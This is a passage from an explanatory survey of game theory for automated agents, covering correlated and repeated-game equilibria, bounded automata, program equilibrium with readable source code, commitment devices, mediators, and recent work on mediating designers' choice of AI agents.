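| **Alice yields** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Alice stands firm** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Let *a* be the probability that the device tells both to yield, *b* that it tells only Alice to yield, *c* that it tells only Bob to yield, and *d* that it tells both to stand firm. If Alice hears "yield," the chances that Bob has heard "yield" or "stand firm" are in the ratio *a* to *b*. Obeying is at least as good as disobeying if 6*a* + 2*b* ≥ 7*a*, or *a* ≤ 2*b*. The other instructions give similar conditions, so the correlated equilibrium with the highest welfare solves this linear program:

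- Maximize 12*a* + 9*b* + 9*c*.
- Alice obeys "yield" if *a* ≤ 2*b* and "stand firm" if 2*d* ≤ *c*.
- Bob obeys "yield" if *a* ≤ 2*c* and "stand firm" if 2*d* ≤ *b*.
- The four probabilities are at least 0 and add up to 1.

Adding the two conditions for "yield" gives *a* ≤ *b* + *c*. Welfare equals 10.5(*a* + *b* + *c*) + 1.5(*a* − *b* − *c*), so it cannot exceed 10.5. It reaches 10.5 only if *d* = 0, *a* = 1/2 and *b* = *c* = 1/4. Half the time, the device then tells both players to yield. The rest of the time it tells only one to yield, choosing each player equally often. Each player's expected payoff is 5.25.

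None of the three Nash equilibria does as well. In two of them, one player stands firm and the other yields, for a total of 9. In the third, each player yields with probability 2/3, and the total averages about 9.33, because both stand firm one time in nine. Even with the device, the players cannot reach the total of 12 they would get if both always yielded, because a player who was sure that the other would yield would stand firm.

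For two players with 100 actions each, the program has 10,000 probabilities and 19,800 conditions for obedience, which an ordinary computer can handle. The two designers need a device they both trust to pick at random and keep the instructions private. Unlike Rosenschein and Genesereth's deals, the instructions need no enforcement. But without enforcement they cannot produce cooperation in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player told to cooperate always gains by defecting.

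### Equilibria of repeated games

Repetition also makes it easier to find a Nash equilibrium, at least for two players. In 2005, Littman and Stone published a polynomial-time algorithm, based on the folk theorem, for games in which players care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. An opponent who only wants to hold a player's payoff down is in effect playing a zero-sum game, so linear programming can find the lowest payoff the opponent can force, called the player's minimax value, and the strategy that forces it. The players then need only a pattern of play that gives each of them at least their minimax value. Machines with a small number of states can follow this pattern and punish departures from it.

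In a three-player game, two players must randomize independently to punish the third, so finding the punishment is no longer a linear problem. *The myth of the Folk Theorem* (Borgs, Chayes and colleagues, 2010) shows how to turn any two-player game into a three-player game whose equilibria, even under infinite repetition, correspond to those of the original game played once. Finding an equilibrium of a repeated three-player game is therefore as hard as finding one of a two-player game played once. An earlier version of the paper extends this result to approximate equilibria, even when every payoff is −1, 0 or 1.

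Borgs and colleagues point out that the result also implies that no computationally efficient learning method can always be a best reply to itself in games with three or more players. If everyone else's program used such a method, a designer could gain in some games by submitting a different program.

Halpern, Pass and Seeman reply in *The truth behind the myth of the Folk theorem* (2019) that the problem becomes tractable if the players have limited computing power. They model players as programs that run in polynomial time and remember what has happened, and they assume that public-key cryptography is secure. An approximate equilibrium can then be computed in polynomial time. The players use encryption to coordinate a punishment in public, and the player being punished lacks the computing power to decipher their plan. A player with unlimited computing power could break the encryption and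 avoid the punishment.

### Machines too small to count the rounds

Computationally limited machines can also sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round, where fully rational players defect throughout. In a finite automaton, each state sets an action, and the current state and the opponent's last action determine the next state. Grim trigger needs two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting forever.

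Suppose two designers play exactly three rounds, without discounting, and each can submit a machine with at most two states. If both submit grim trigger, each gets 9. The table lists a designer's available plans against grim trigger, except those that cooperate after the opponent has begun to defect.

| Actions in the three rounds | States needed | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate, cooperate | 1 | 9 |
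| Defect, defect, defect | 1 | 7 |
| Cooperate, defect, defect | 2 | 9 |
| Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 3 | 11 |

A designer can gain only by having the automaton defect in the last round, which requires three states. While the opponent keeps cooperating, the automaton receives the same input after every round, so it can keep track of the round only by moving to a new state. If automata are limited to two states, neither designer can gain by switching to another machine, so cooperation throughout is an equilibrium. The same reasoning applies to *n* rounds with any limit below *n* states. It assumes that the automata cannot draw random numbers. A two-state machine that left its cooperative state with probability one half after each round would average 9.5 in the three-round game, more than it would get by cooperating throughout.

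Abraham Neyman proved in 1985 that cooperation is possible even when the machines have enough states to count the rounds. According to Halpern's summary of the result, if the number of states lies between *n*^(1/*k*) and *n*^*k*, some equilibrium gives each player an average of more than 3 − 1/*k* per round. In Neyman's construction, the machines exchange messages in the opening rounds, coded as sequences of cooperation and defection. A machine that fails to repeat a message correctly faces defection for the rest of the game. Each designer draws a machine at random, so the other designer cannot know which message is coming and needs a machine with enough states to answer all of them. Using some of those states to count rounds would gain 2 points at the end, but would risk losing cooperation for nearly the whole game.

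Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis later widened the range of machine sizes known to allow cooperation. In a long enough game of *n* rounds, some equilibrium gives each player an average payoff above 3 − ε if at least one machine has fewer than 2^(*cn*) states, where *c* = ε/(12(1 + ε)). If both machines have at least 2^(*n* − 1) states, the only equilibrium is for both players to defect in every round.

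Ordinary programs are probably too large for these results to matter. A program with *k* bits of memory has 2^*k* states, so ten bits are enough to count a thousand rounds. For an average payoff above 2.9, *c* is about 0.0076, so even if the theorem applied at 10,000 rounds, one of the machines would be limited to about 75 bits of memory. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium under the theorem, so small machines can cooperate but won't necessarily do so.

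### When designers prefer simple machines

In 1986 Ariel Rubinstein studied designers who can give their machines as many states as they like but prefer fewer, and he extended the analysis with Dilip Abreu in 1988. In one version of their model, a designer chooses the machine with the highest payoff and breaks ties in favor of the one with fewer states. Grim trigger is then no longer an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. When both machines cooperate, neither ever enters its defecting state, so each designer can remove that state without lowering the payoff. The smaller machine always cooperates, however, so the other designer can exploit it.

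Cooperation survives if the machines use their punishment states at the beginning. Consider a machine with three states that defects for two rounds and then cooperates for as long as its opponent does. If the opponent defects, the machine starts again and requires two rounds of mutual defection before it resumes cooperating. Two such machines each get a payoff of 1 in the first two rounds and 3 in every round after that. A designer who departs from cooperation gets 5, 1 and 1 over three rounds instead of 3, 3 and 3. This leaves the designer worse off if γ + γ² is greater than 1, which means γ is above about 0.62. A machine with fewer states could not count the two opening rounds, so neither designer has a reason to use a simpler one.

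The preference for simplicity eliminates many of the equilibria that the folk theorem allows. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two machines in equilibrium can combine rounds of mutual cooperation with rounds of mutual defection, or take turns exploiting each other, but they cannot mix the two patterns. The result also depends on how simplicity is defined. Jeffrey Banks and Rangarajan Sundaram showed in 1990 that if designers also prefer machines with fewer transitions between states, only constant defection remains.

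### The best program a computer can run

Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser objected in 1995 that research on automated negotiation took perfect rationality for granted. In Zlotkin and Rosenschein's delivery problems, the agents know exactly how far they would have to travel under any deal. A real delivery company has to plan routes for many vehicles and addresses, and no known method quickly finds the best routes in every large case. Its agent must therefore decide how much computing to do before it knows what a deal is worth. Sandholm and Lesser added the cost of computing to a model of how such agents form coalitions, and found that this cost could change which coalitions were worthwhile and which were stable.

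Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed a different standard the same year, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*. A program is *bounded optimal* if no other program running on the same machine would do better on average in its environment. A bounded-optimal program can make a slightly inferior choice to meet a deadline instead of finding the perfect choice too late. The standard applies to the whole program rather than to each decision, which suits designers because they choose programs, not individual actions. But when the environment contains other designers' programs, the best program depends on what those designers submit, so each designer still faces a game.

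*Game Theory with Costly Computation*, by Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass, models games in which players choose Turing machines and payoffs can depend on how much computation the machines do. In one example, a player receives a large number and can say whether it is prime, gaining $2 if right and losing $1,000 if wrong, or can decline to answer and receive $1. Under standard theory, the player should work out the answer, but if the computation costs more than the extra dollar, the rational choice is to decline.

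Cooperation can also be rational when computation reduces the designers' payoffs. Suppose two programs play Tit for Tat in a Prisoner's Dilemma of 50 rounds, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. Defecting in the last round gains 2 points, which are worth only about 0.011 at the start. If keeping count of the rounds reduces a designer's payoff by more than that, neither designer gains by adding a counter.

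However, a game can have no equilibrium when players' payoffs include a penalty for computation. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that choosing at random carries a slightly larger penalty than always making the same move. For any random strategy, some fixed move does at least as well against the opponent and carries a smaller penalty, so nobody randomizes in equilibrium. But if both players make fixed moves, at least one of them can gain by switching to the move that beats the other's. The game therefore has no equilibrium, so Nash's guarantee does not extend to games with computation penalties.

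Equilibrium also played a small role in early competitions between programs. Shoham reported in 2008 that almost none of the entrants in the Trading Agent Competition used the game's Nash equilibrium, although two used something like an approximate equilibrium based on data. A top-scoring poker program did compute equilibria for a simplified version of poker. More commonly, designers spent most of their effort on search, planning and rules of thumb, and only a little on reasoning about opponents.

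Zlotkin and Rosenschein's part of the original claim holds up best, because a program is a definite strategy however little it computes. Varian's argument holds where the rules provide a dominant strategy or where a known method can solve the game in the time available. In other games, a designer can at most look for the program that does best against its likely opponents, among those the available computer can run.

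## Programs that cooperate with exact copies of themselves

Two designers' programs are in equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, even though no program is a best response to every opponent. Suppose the programs can read each other before a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and both designers submit a simple program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The two programs then cooperate, and they are in equilibrium. Several researchers described this *exact-copy program* between 1984 and 2004, at least two of them independently.

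### A tournament for programs that can read

The idea grew out of an argument about people that the game theorist Anatol Rapoport suggested in 1966 for cooperating in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. If both players are completely rational and know this about each other, each can expect the other to reach the same conclusion, just as two good students get the same answer to a sum. The only possible outcomes are then mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and both players prefer mutual cooperation. This resembles the argument about an agent that plays against its own copy, and the same objection applies.

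In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Howard (1988) tried to make the argument clearer by replacing the players with programs. He imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once and receives its opponent's code as data. He credited Binmore with the underlying idea of studying players who have their own code written on their foreheads.

Suppose five programs in the tournament always defect and five are exact-copy programs. Howard's payoffs were 2 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. Each defector earns 9 points from its nine games. Each exact-copy program earns 13, with 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors.

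A program can't recognize its own text by storing a complete copy of itself for comparison, because that copy would have to contain another copy, and so on forever. Howard solved this by writing a set of instructions followed by the same instructions in quotation marks. The instructions check whether the other program's text begins with the quoted passage and then repeats it in quotation marks. His version in the programming language BASIC has 18 lines of instructions, 18 lines of data that repeat them and a final END line.

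Programs take much longer to recognize copies of themselves when they cannot read each other's code. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, and one entrant tried to identify a copy of itself by its moves. According to Howard, this took 56 rounds.

Just before his paper was printed, Howard learned that Preston McAfee, an economist at the University of Western Ontario, had reached the same result in an unpublished 1984 article. Ariel Rubinstein discussed such programs in a 1998 book on bounded rationality. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz named the concept in *Program Equilibrium* and proved a general theorem about it. He was thinking of software agents that act for people on the internet, such as eBay's automatic bidders. He traced the idea to John von Neumann's observation that a program is both a set of instructions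 and a file that other programs can read.

### Program equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Let the base game have players 1 to *n*, and let *uᵢ* be player *i*'s payoff. In the program game, each designer *i* submits a program *pᵢ*. Every program can read all the submitted texts, and it outputs an action or a set of probabilities for choosing among actions. The programs' random draws are independent of one another. Let *Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *pₙ*) be designer *i*'s expected payoff from the resulting actions. The programs form a program equilibrium if, for every designer *i* and every alternative program *q*,

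*Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *q*, …, *pₙ*) ≤ *Uᵢ*(*p*₁, …, *pᵢ*, …, *pₙ*),

where *q* takes the place of *pᵢ* on the left.

This definition requires every program to produce an answer. Tennenholtz used a small programming language without loops, so that no program in it can run forever, and assumed a heavy penalty for submitting an invalid program. In that language, the exact-copy program is essentially this:

```
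IF other program's text = my text
   THEN cooperate
   ELSE defect
```

If Alice and Bob both submit the exact-copy program, the texts match and each gets 3. If Alice submits anything else, the texts no longer match, so Bob's program defects. Alice then gets 1 if her program defects and 0 if it cooperates, so she loses at least 2 by switching. The same is true for Bob, so the two exact-copy programs form a program equilibrium.

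A faster computer or a better prediction of Bob's move would not help Alice, because any change to her text makes Bob's program defect. No one can exploit the exact-copy program, because it cooperates only with a program that also cooperates. It defects against a program that always cooperates, and its own designer then gets a payoff of 5.

The exact-copy program is still not dominant, and neither is any other program. Bob could submit a program that cooperates only with the text of one particular program that always defects. Alice's only best response would be to submit that text, which would earn her 5. But if Bob submits the exact-copy program, her only best response is to submit the same program, so no single text is best in both cases.

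### Tennenholtz's folk theorem

Tennenholtz extended the result to every finite game with any number of players. His theorem states that a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when it meets two conditions:

- The players can obtain these payoffs by each choosing an action or randomizing independently.
- Each player's payoff is at least that player's minimax value.

To prove that these conditions are sufficient, choose a strategy for each player that together produce the desired payoffs. For each player *i*, also choose strategies with which the others can hold *i* to the minimax value. All designers then submit the same text, which contains the complete list of strategies and these instructions:

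1. Compare the other players' programs with this one, in order from player 1 to player *n*. If player *i*'s text is different, play your part in punishing player *i* and stop.
2. If all the texts match, play your part in producing the desired payoffs.

The players may have different roles, although their programs' texts must be identical. Tennenholtz therefore gave each program access to its owner's number, called MY INDEX, so that the programs of players 2 and 3, for example, can look up different entries in the same list.

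If everyone submits this program, everyone gets the desired payoff. If only player *i* submits something else, all the other programs detect the same mismatch and jointly punish *i*. Player *i* then gets no more than the minimax value, and so gains nothing by switching.

A three-player game in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) shows why the programs must identify the right player. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives only the defector 8. Player 1 can do nothing, or can transfer 3 from player 2 to player 3 or from player 3 to player 2. If players 2 and 3 cooperate and player 1 does nothing, everyone gets 6. If only player 2 defects and player 1 does nothing, player 2 gets 11.

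To make this unprofitable, player 1 has to take 3 from player 2 while player 3 also defects. Player 2 then gets 5, which is less than 6. If only one of them responds, player 2 still gets 8. If player 1 takes the 3 from player 3 by mistake, player 2 gets 11 even though player 3 defects. Tennenholtz's program avoids this mistake because the other two programs can detect whose text has changed.

The conditions are also necessary. Since the programs randomize independently, they can produce only payoffs that independent strategies could also produce. No player can get less than the minimax value, because a program in Tennenholtz's language can check whether two texts are identical but can't examine them in any other way. Each of the other programs therefore responds the same way to every text that matches none of theirs. A designer can work out these responses and submit a new text that plays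 the best action against them, which by definition earns at least the minimax value.

Players who randomize independently cannot always reach the average payoffs that a shared coin would allow. Suppose again that Alice and Bob want to meet but prefer different restaurants. Each gets 2 for meeting at their own favorite, 1 for meeting at the other's and 0 if they miss each other. If both could see the same coin toss, they could use it to choose a restaurant and get 1.5 each on average. If each tosses a separate coin, they miss each other half the time and average 0.75 each, the highest equal payoff that independent strategies allow. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs, however, independent strategies can produce every average payoff that a shared coin could.

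Tennenholtz left the mixing of programs for later work. Cooper and colleagues define a version of the program game in which all programs receive the same sequence of random numbers. An exact-copy program could then use the first number to choose the restaurant, and 1.5 each would become an equilibrium payoff.

### Unequal and inefficient equilibria

The theorem allows other equilibria in the Prisoner's Dilemma besides mutual cooperation. Suppose both designers submit a program that defects if the two programs' texts differ. If the texts match, the program always cooperates as player 1 and cooperates with probability one half as player 2. Player 1 then averages 1.5 (3 half the time and 0 otherwise), and player 2 averages 4 (3 half the time and 5 otherwise). Either designer would get at most 1 by submitting a different program, so this is also a program equilibrium.

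The outcome is Pareto efficient, although its welfare of 5.5 is below the 6 from mutual cooperation. It can also be more unequal. If player 2 cooperates with probability *q*, player 1 gets 3*q* and player 2 gets 5 − 2*q*, and player 1 has no reason to switch as long as *q* is at least one third. When *q* is exactly one third, player 1 gets 1, the same as from mutual defection, and player 2 gets about 4.33.

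Two programs that always defect also form a program equilibrium, in which each player earns 1. If Bob's program defects whatever it reads, Alice can't earn more than 1 with any program. The theorem shows that readable programs make efficient outcomes possible, but it doesn't predict whether designers will reach one, or which one.

Howard's tournament offers one reason to expect cooperation. Suppose 98 programs always defect and two identical programs cooperate only with exact copies of themselves. Each player earns 3 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. Over 99 games, each defector earns 99 and each of the two copies earns 101. If designers gradually adopt whatever earns more, the exact-copy program will spread. Howard also observed that once everyone uses it, a small group of different programs does badly.

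However, the same process can preserve a bad convention. A population that uses the unequal program above, with player numbers assigned at random, averages 2.75 per game. Two newcomers whose programs cooperate fully with each other would get 3 from their one game together but only 1 from each game against anyone else. They would average less than the rest of the population and disappear.

### The objection that the game has changed

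Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that Binmore rejected cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational, although he had proposed letting players exchange their code. They quote him insisting that a rational player must be able to deal with opponents who reason differently and to exploit their mistakes. The exact-copy program does this in a limited way, since it defects against a program that always cooperates. But it also defects against an opponent that would cooperate with any program that cooperated back.

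A broader objection, which is correct, is that the program game replaces the Prisoner's Dilemma with another game instead of solving it. An equilibrium of the program game therefore does not show that defecting was a mistake in the base game. It also does not fully vindicate Rapoport's argument, because exact-copy programs cooperate after comparing two files, without reasoning about rationality.

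Repeated games change the original game in a similar way, and economists still use them when people meet repeatedly. Likewise, program equilibrium is useful if designers face a program game, which requires that the text each program reads is the text that runs. Tennenholtz ensures this by assuming a computer that receives all the programs and runs them.

Designers may also have a reason to make their code readable. If Alice could hide her code, Bob's exact-copy program would find no match and would defect, so she would get at most 1. She would get 3 by submitting a readable copy of Bob's program. But if Bob hides his code and defects, Alice gains nothing by revealing hers, so both could also keep hiding their code.

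Howard considered a related objection, that two players with the same program are one player, so there is no conflict to resolve. He answered that the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the Prisoner's Dilemma and differ in everything else. One can also write two different programs, each of which recognizes the other but not itself. Even identical programs do not give their owners identical interests. If each owner cared about the sum of the payoffs, both would get 6 from mutual cooperation, 5 if one player defected and 2 from mutual defection. Cooperation would then be dominant, and the programs would not need to compare texts. The program that gives its two owners payoffs of 1.5 and 4 shows that owners' interests can conflict even when their programs are identical.

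### How small differences break cooperation

The exact-copy program's main practical weakness is that it defects against any program whose code differs from its own, however slightly. Howard noted that a few extra spaces were enough to produce a different type of program. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example that an agent written in C++ and one written in Python would defect against each other even if they followed the same rule. Barasz and colleagues, who call the program CliqueBot, compare a population of such programs to warring cliques.

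In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a mismatch loses the designers only the gains from cooperation. Both get 1, as they would if they had submitted programs that always defect. In other games, a mismatch can be much worse. In the earlier version of Chicken, both players get 6 if both yield and 0 if both stand firm, and a player who yields to a firm opponent gets 2. An exact-copy program can sustain 6 each by yielding to its copy and standing firm against any other text. If one designer adds a comment to the code, the texts no longer match, so both programs stand firm and both designers get 0, which is less than the minimax value of 2.

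Suppose Alice thinks that the text of Bob's program will match hers with probability *q* and will otherwise be a slightly different version of the same program. Submitting the exact-copy program earns her 6*q* on average. A program that always yields earns her 2 for certain, because either version of Bob's program will stand firm against it. She should therefore submit the exact-copy program only if *q* is above one third. The equilibrium calculation leaves out this risk because it treats the other designer's text as fixed.

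Designers who can communicate can solve the problem by agreeing on a text in advance. Unlike the agents in Rosenschein and Genesereth's deals, they do not need anyone to enforce the agreement, because submitting a different text triggers the punishment. But they may disagree about which text to use, since the choice can affect how the gains are divided. Designers who have never met have no obvious way to settle on the same text from the infinitely many that would work.

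Programs can tolerate some differences by deleting comments and extra spaces before comparing texts, or by keeping a list of other programs to cooperate with. The designer must make sure every program on the list will cooperate in return, and Barasz and colleagues object that this leaves the important reasoning to the designer. Nakayama, an economist at Keio University, extended Howard's idea to a "kinship-recognizing" program that cooperates with similar programs as well as with itself.

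Howard also described a program that can cooperate with an opponent whose text differs from its own. It runs on a fast computer, works out what a slower opponent will do and makes the same move. The designer of a slower program should therefore make it cooperate whenever it recognizes the fast program, just as Bob cooperates when Alice is bound to match him. As in Matching Pennies, the method works only against an opponent with less computing power.

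### Comparing meanings instead of texts

A more ambitious remedy is for a program to cooperate with any program that behaves the same way it does, however the other program is written. *Program equilibrium* (van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, 2011) distinguishes a program's text from its meaning, the function that determines its action for every combination of texts it might read. Many different texts can have the same meaning. Ideally, a program would cooperate if the other program's meaning were the same as its own.

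No program can decide in every case whether two programs behave the same. For any computation, one can write a program that cooperates unless the computation finishes within as many steps as the opponent's text has characters. This program always gives an answer, and its behavior matches that of an unconditional cooperator if and only if the computation never finishes. A general test for equal behavior could therefore determine whether any given computation finishes, which Turing proved no program can do.

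Van der Hoek and colleagues instead let a program check a narrower condition, such as whether the other player will cooperate in this game. They draw on *model checking*, a technique for verifying that a system with finitely many states has a desired property. They replace ordinary programs with decision trees, in which each branch has a condition about what the players have done or will do. A player can then adopt the rule "I cooperate if you cooperate" without requiring the other player's program to have the same text.

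Such rules can be circular, because each player's action may depend on the other's. Van der Hoek and colleagues therefore look for *coherent* outcomes, in which each player's decisions satisfy the conditions in their own rule. The table shows what happens if Alice cooperates exactly when Bob does.

| Bob's rule | Coherent outcomes |
|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Both cooperate |
| Always defect | Both defect |
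| Cooperate exactly when Alice does | Both cooperate, or both defect |
| Cooperate exactly when Alice defects | None |

In the third case, the rules allow cooperation but do not determine whether it happens. In the last case, if Alice cooperates, Bob must defect, so Alice must defect too, but then Bob must cooperate. Van der Hoek and colleagues identify a condition that guarantees exactly one coherent outcome, and show that deciding whether any coherent outcome exists is NP-complete in general.

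Barasz and colleagues object that this approach gives an agent no usable procedure, because many interesting pairs of rules have several coherent outcomes or none. The exact-copy program avoids the circularity because it does not predict what its opponent will do. A program that makes such a prediction needs a way to reach it, such as searching for a proof that the opponent will cooperate or running a simulation that is certain to stop.

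## Contracts, mediators and private information

Conditional commitments can take forms other than source code. A shop makes one when it promises to match its competitors' prices, and so does a company that signs a contract on condition that the other party signs too. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) describes all of these with a single model, and its theorem includes payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem about programs leaves out.

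Such promises can be circular, like the decision rules that van der Hoek and colleagues studied. If two shops each advertise a product at $500 and promise to charge $50 less than any competitor charges, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each commitment depend on the other side's commitment rather than on the resulting action. If the shops instead promise to charge $50 less than any competitor's advertised price, both charge $450.

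Anything that turns the other side's commitment into an action in this way is a *commitment device*. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each spouse can hire a tough lawyer, a flexible lawyer or no lawyer. A tough lawyer always defects, while a flexible lawyer cooperates only with another flexible lawyer. With the usual payoffs, hiring a flexible lawyer earns 3 if the other spouse does the same, while every alternative earns at most 1. If the other spouse does anything else, a flexible lawyer still does at least as well as any alternative, so hiring one is a weakly dominant strategy. The couple can choose only from this short list, unlike players in the program game, where no program is dominant.

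Conditional commitments can also harm outsiders. If every shop in a town matches the lowest price, a shop that cuts its price wins no customers from the others. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work in which such promises made charging the monopoly price a dominant strategy for every seller. This is *collusion*, cooperation at the expense of someone outside the game, in this case the customers who pay the higher price.

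### A lottery that neither player controls

In another of Kalai and colleagues' games, Alice and Bob compete for a prize.

| | Bob fights | Bob gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **Alice gives way** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Each player's minimax value is 2. They could average 5 each by tossing a coin to decide who gives way, but programs that randomize independently cannot reach that average. If each fights with probability *p*, each averages 2*p*² + 10*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than 3.125. A correlated equilibrium cannot give them 5 each either, because fighting is a dominant strategy.

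Kalai and colleagues solve the problem with a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player submits a contract, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback action. The devices then do the following:

1. If the contracts are identical, they add the two numbers and drop the whole part of the sum. If the remainder is below one half, Alice fights and Bob gives way. Otherwise Bob fights and Alice gives way.
2. If the contracts differ, both players take their fallback actions.

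Suppose Alice submits 0.7 and Bob submits 0.6. The sum is 1.3 and the remainder is 0.3, so Alice gets the prize. If Bob picks his number uniformly at random, every remainder is equally likely whatever number Alice chooses. She cannot improve her chances, and neither can Bob, so each averages 5. A player who submits a different contract faces an opponent whose fallback action is to fight, and gets at most 2. In some games the harshest punishment is random. Each player then draws the fallback action before the game starts, and no device can react to the draw.

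With devices of this kind, the players in any finite two-player game can reach every feasible, individually rational payoff in some equilibrium, including payoffs that require a shared coin flip. Each player can also play the base game without committing to anything. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) traces the difference from Tennenholtz's theorem to when randomness enters. In Tennenholtz's model, each designer chooses a program without randomizing, and the program may draw random numbers as it runs. In the later model, a designer can choose a device at random, but the device itself contains no randomness. This allows more payoffs because each device can take account of the result of the other designer's random draw before it acts.

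The numbers have to stay secret until both players have submitted one, or the second player could choose a number that wins. The players could use sealed envelopes. Kalai and colleagues also suggest a cryptographic method, in which each player openly submits a large number that is the product of two or three primes. One player gets the prize if both products have the same number of prime factors, and the other gets it if they don't. In practice, only the player who made a product knows how many factors it has, and that player can prove it later by revealing the factors. Such a contract also needs a rule for players who refuse to reveal their factors, such as treating a refusal as a loss.

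As with programs, the theorem does not determine which of the many equilibria the players will choose. Kalai and colleagues imagine a real estate office with a large stock of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They think the buyer and seller will probably settle on the same contract if the two can talk first, even though nothing they say is binding.

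### Mediators

Dov Monderer and Moshe Tennenholtz studied a different way to commit, in which players can delegate their moves to a *mediator*, a trusted party that plays for them by a rule it announces beforehand. The mediator cannot force anyone to delegate or control the moves of those who play for themselves.

Suppose a mediator in the Prisoner's Dilemma announces that it will cooperate for both players if both delegate to it, and will defect for a player who delegates alone. Each player can now cooperate, defect or delegate.

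| | Bob delegates | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice delegates** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Alice cooperates** | 0, 5 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice defects** | 1, 1 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If both players delegate, each gets 3. If only Bob delegates, Alice gets at most 1. If Bob plays for himself and Alice delegates, the mediator defects for her, so she gets the same as if she had defected. Delegating is therefore weakly dominant. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium, because Alice gets 1 against a defecting Bob whether she delegates or defects. Unlike with exact-copy programs, neither player has to match the other's text.

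In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by deviating alone. A *strong equilibrium* also requires that no group of players can change their strategies together in a way that benefits every member. Mutual defection in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma is a Nash equilibrium but not a strong one, because both players gain if both switch to cooperation. When both delegate to the mediator, however, no joint change would give both more than 3. Tennenholtz, in *Game-Theoretic Recommendations*, calls this a strong mediated equilibrium.

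Groups can be harder to hold together in games with more than two players. Suppose each player names one other player. Two players who name each other get 3 each, and everyone else gets nothing. With three players, a mediator that treats everyone equally can give them at most 2 each on average, by picking a pair at random. Any two of them can then leave the mediator, name each other and get 3 each. With four players, the mediator can form two pairs, so everyone gets 3 and no group can gain by leaving.

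Tennenholtz reports a general result of this kind for symmetric games, in which all players have the same options and payoffs. If the number of players is divisible by *k*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *k*), some mediator can achieve the highest possible welfare and withstand deviations by groups of up to *k* players. His example is the Israeli parliament, which has 120 members. Because 5! is 120, a mediator could withstand deviations by groups of up to five members in any such game. When the number of players is not divisible by *k*!, whether such a mediator exists depends on the game. A mediator can withstand deviations by groups of every size if the symmetric game is also *balanced*, which roughly means that the players can share the total payoff so that no group could secure more by acting on its own. In *Routing Mediators*, Rozenfeld and Tennenholtz study mediators with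 different amounts of information and find a class that can sustain fair and efficient outcomes despite possible deviations by groups.

A mediator with money can influence even players who do not delegate to it. In an example from Tennenholtz, Alice and Bob each choose a fast service worth 6 or a slow one worth 4, and if they choose the same service, each gets half its value. The mediator promises to pay Alice 10 if both choose the fast service, and to pay Bob 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast service is then best for Alice and the slow one best for Bob, whatever the other does, so they choose different services and the mediator pays nothing. However, a mediator can obtain an outcome for free only if that outcome is already an equilibrium of the base game. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is not an equilibrium, so the mediator would have to pay to obtain it.

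### Mediating the choice of AI agents

In their 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz of the Technion in Israel apply these ideas to how designers choose which AI agents to deploy. In one of their examples, two designers' agents negotiate a contract. Each designer can use an expensive model or a cheap one, and the second designer can also add a tool that looks up market prices. The tool makes the negotiation more efficient but shifts bargaining power to its owner. In the only equilibrium, both designers use cheap models, the second adds the tool, and each gets a payoff of 3.90. If both had used expensive models without the tool, the first would have got 3.91 and the second 4.23.

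If the platform that hosts the negotiation bans the tool, both designers still choose cheap models, but their payoffs become 4.62 and 3.85. Welfare rises from 7.80 to 8.47, although the second designer's payoff falls slightly. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge that mediation can make some participants worse off, and suggest that the mediator could be obliged to prevent this.

Madmon and Tennenholtz also tested their proposal on recorded bargaining games between 13 language models, in which two agents take turns making offers. They used each pair's average payoffs, over many versions of the game, as the payoffs to two designers who each choose a model. Without a mediator, the only equilibrium was for the designer whose agent moves first to choose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and for the other to choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which gave them a combined payoff of about 0.073.

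Madmon and Tennenholtz then calculated the effect of two kinds of mediation. In the first, the platform offered only Google's Gemini models. When it offered all of them except Gemini 1.5 Flash, welfare in the new equilibrium was about 11 percent higher. Including Gemini 1.5 Flash added a second equilibrium that was worse than having no mediator. In the second, the platform recommended a pair of models, drawn at random from a chosen distribution, and gave the designers vouchers if both followed the recommendation. Welfare rose by about 30 percent, and the vouchers cost the platform about 10 percent of the original welfare.

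These results show that designers can miss gains when they choose models separately, but the results were calculated from past games, and no designers chose models under either scheme. The platform would also need to know the payoffs for every pair of models and recalculate them as new models appeared. Otherwise it might ban the wrong models, as the case of Gemini 1.5 Flash illustrates.

### Trades that rational bargainers miss

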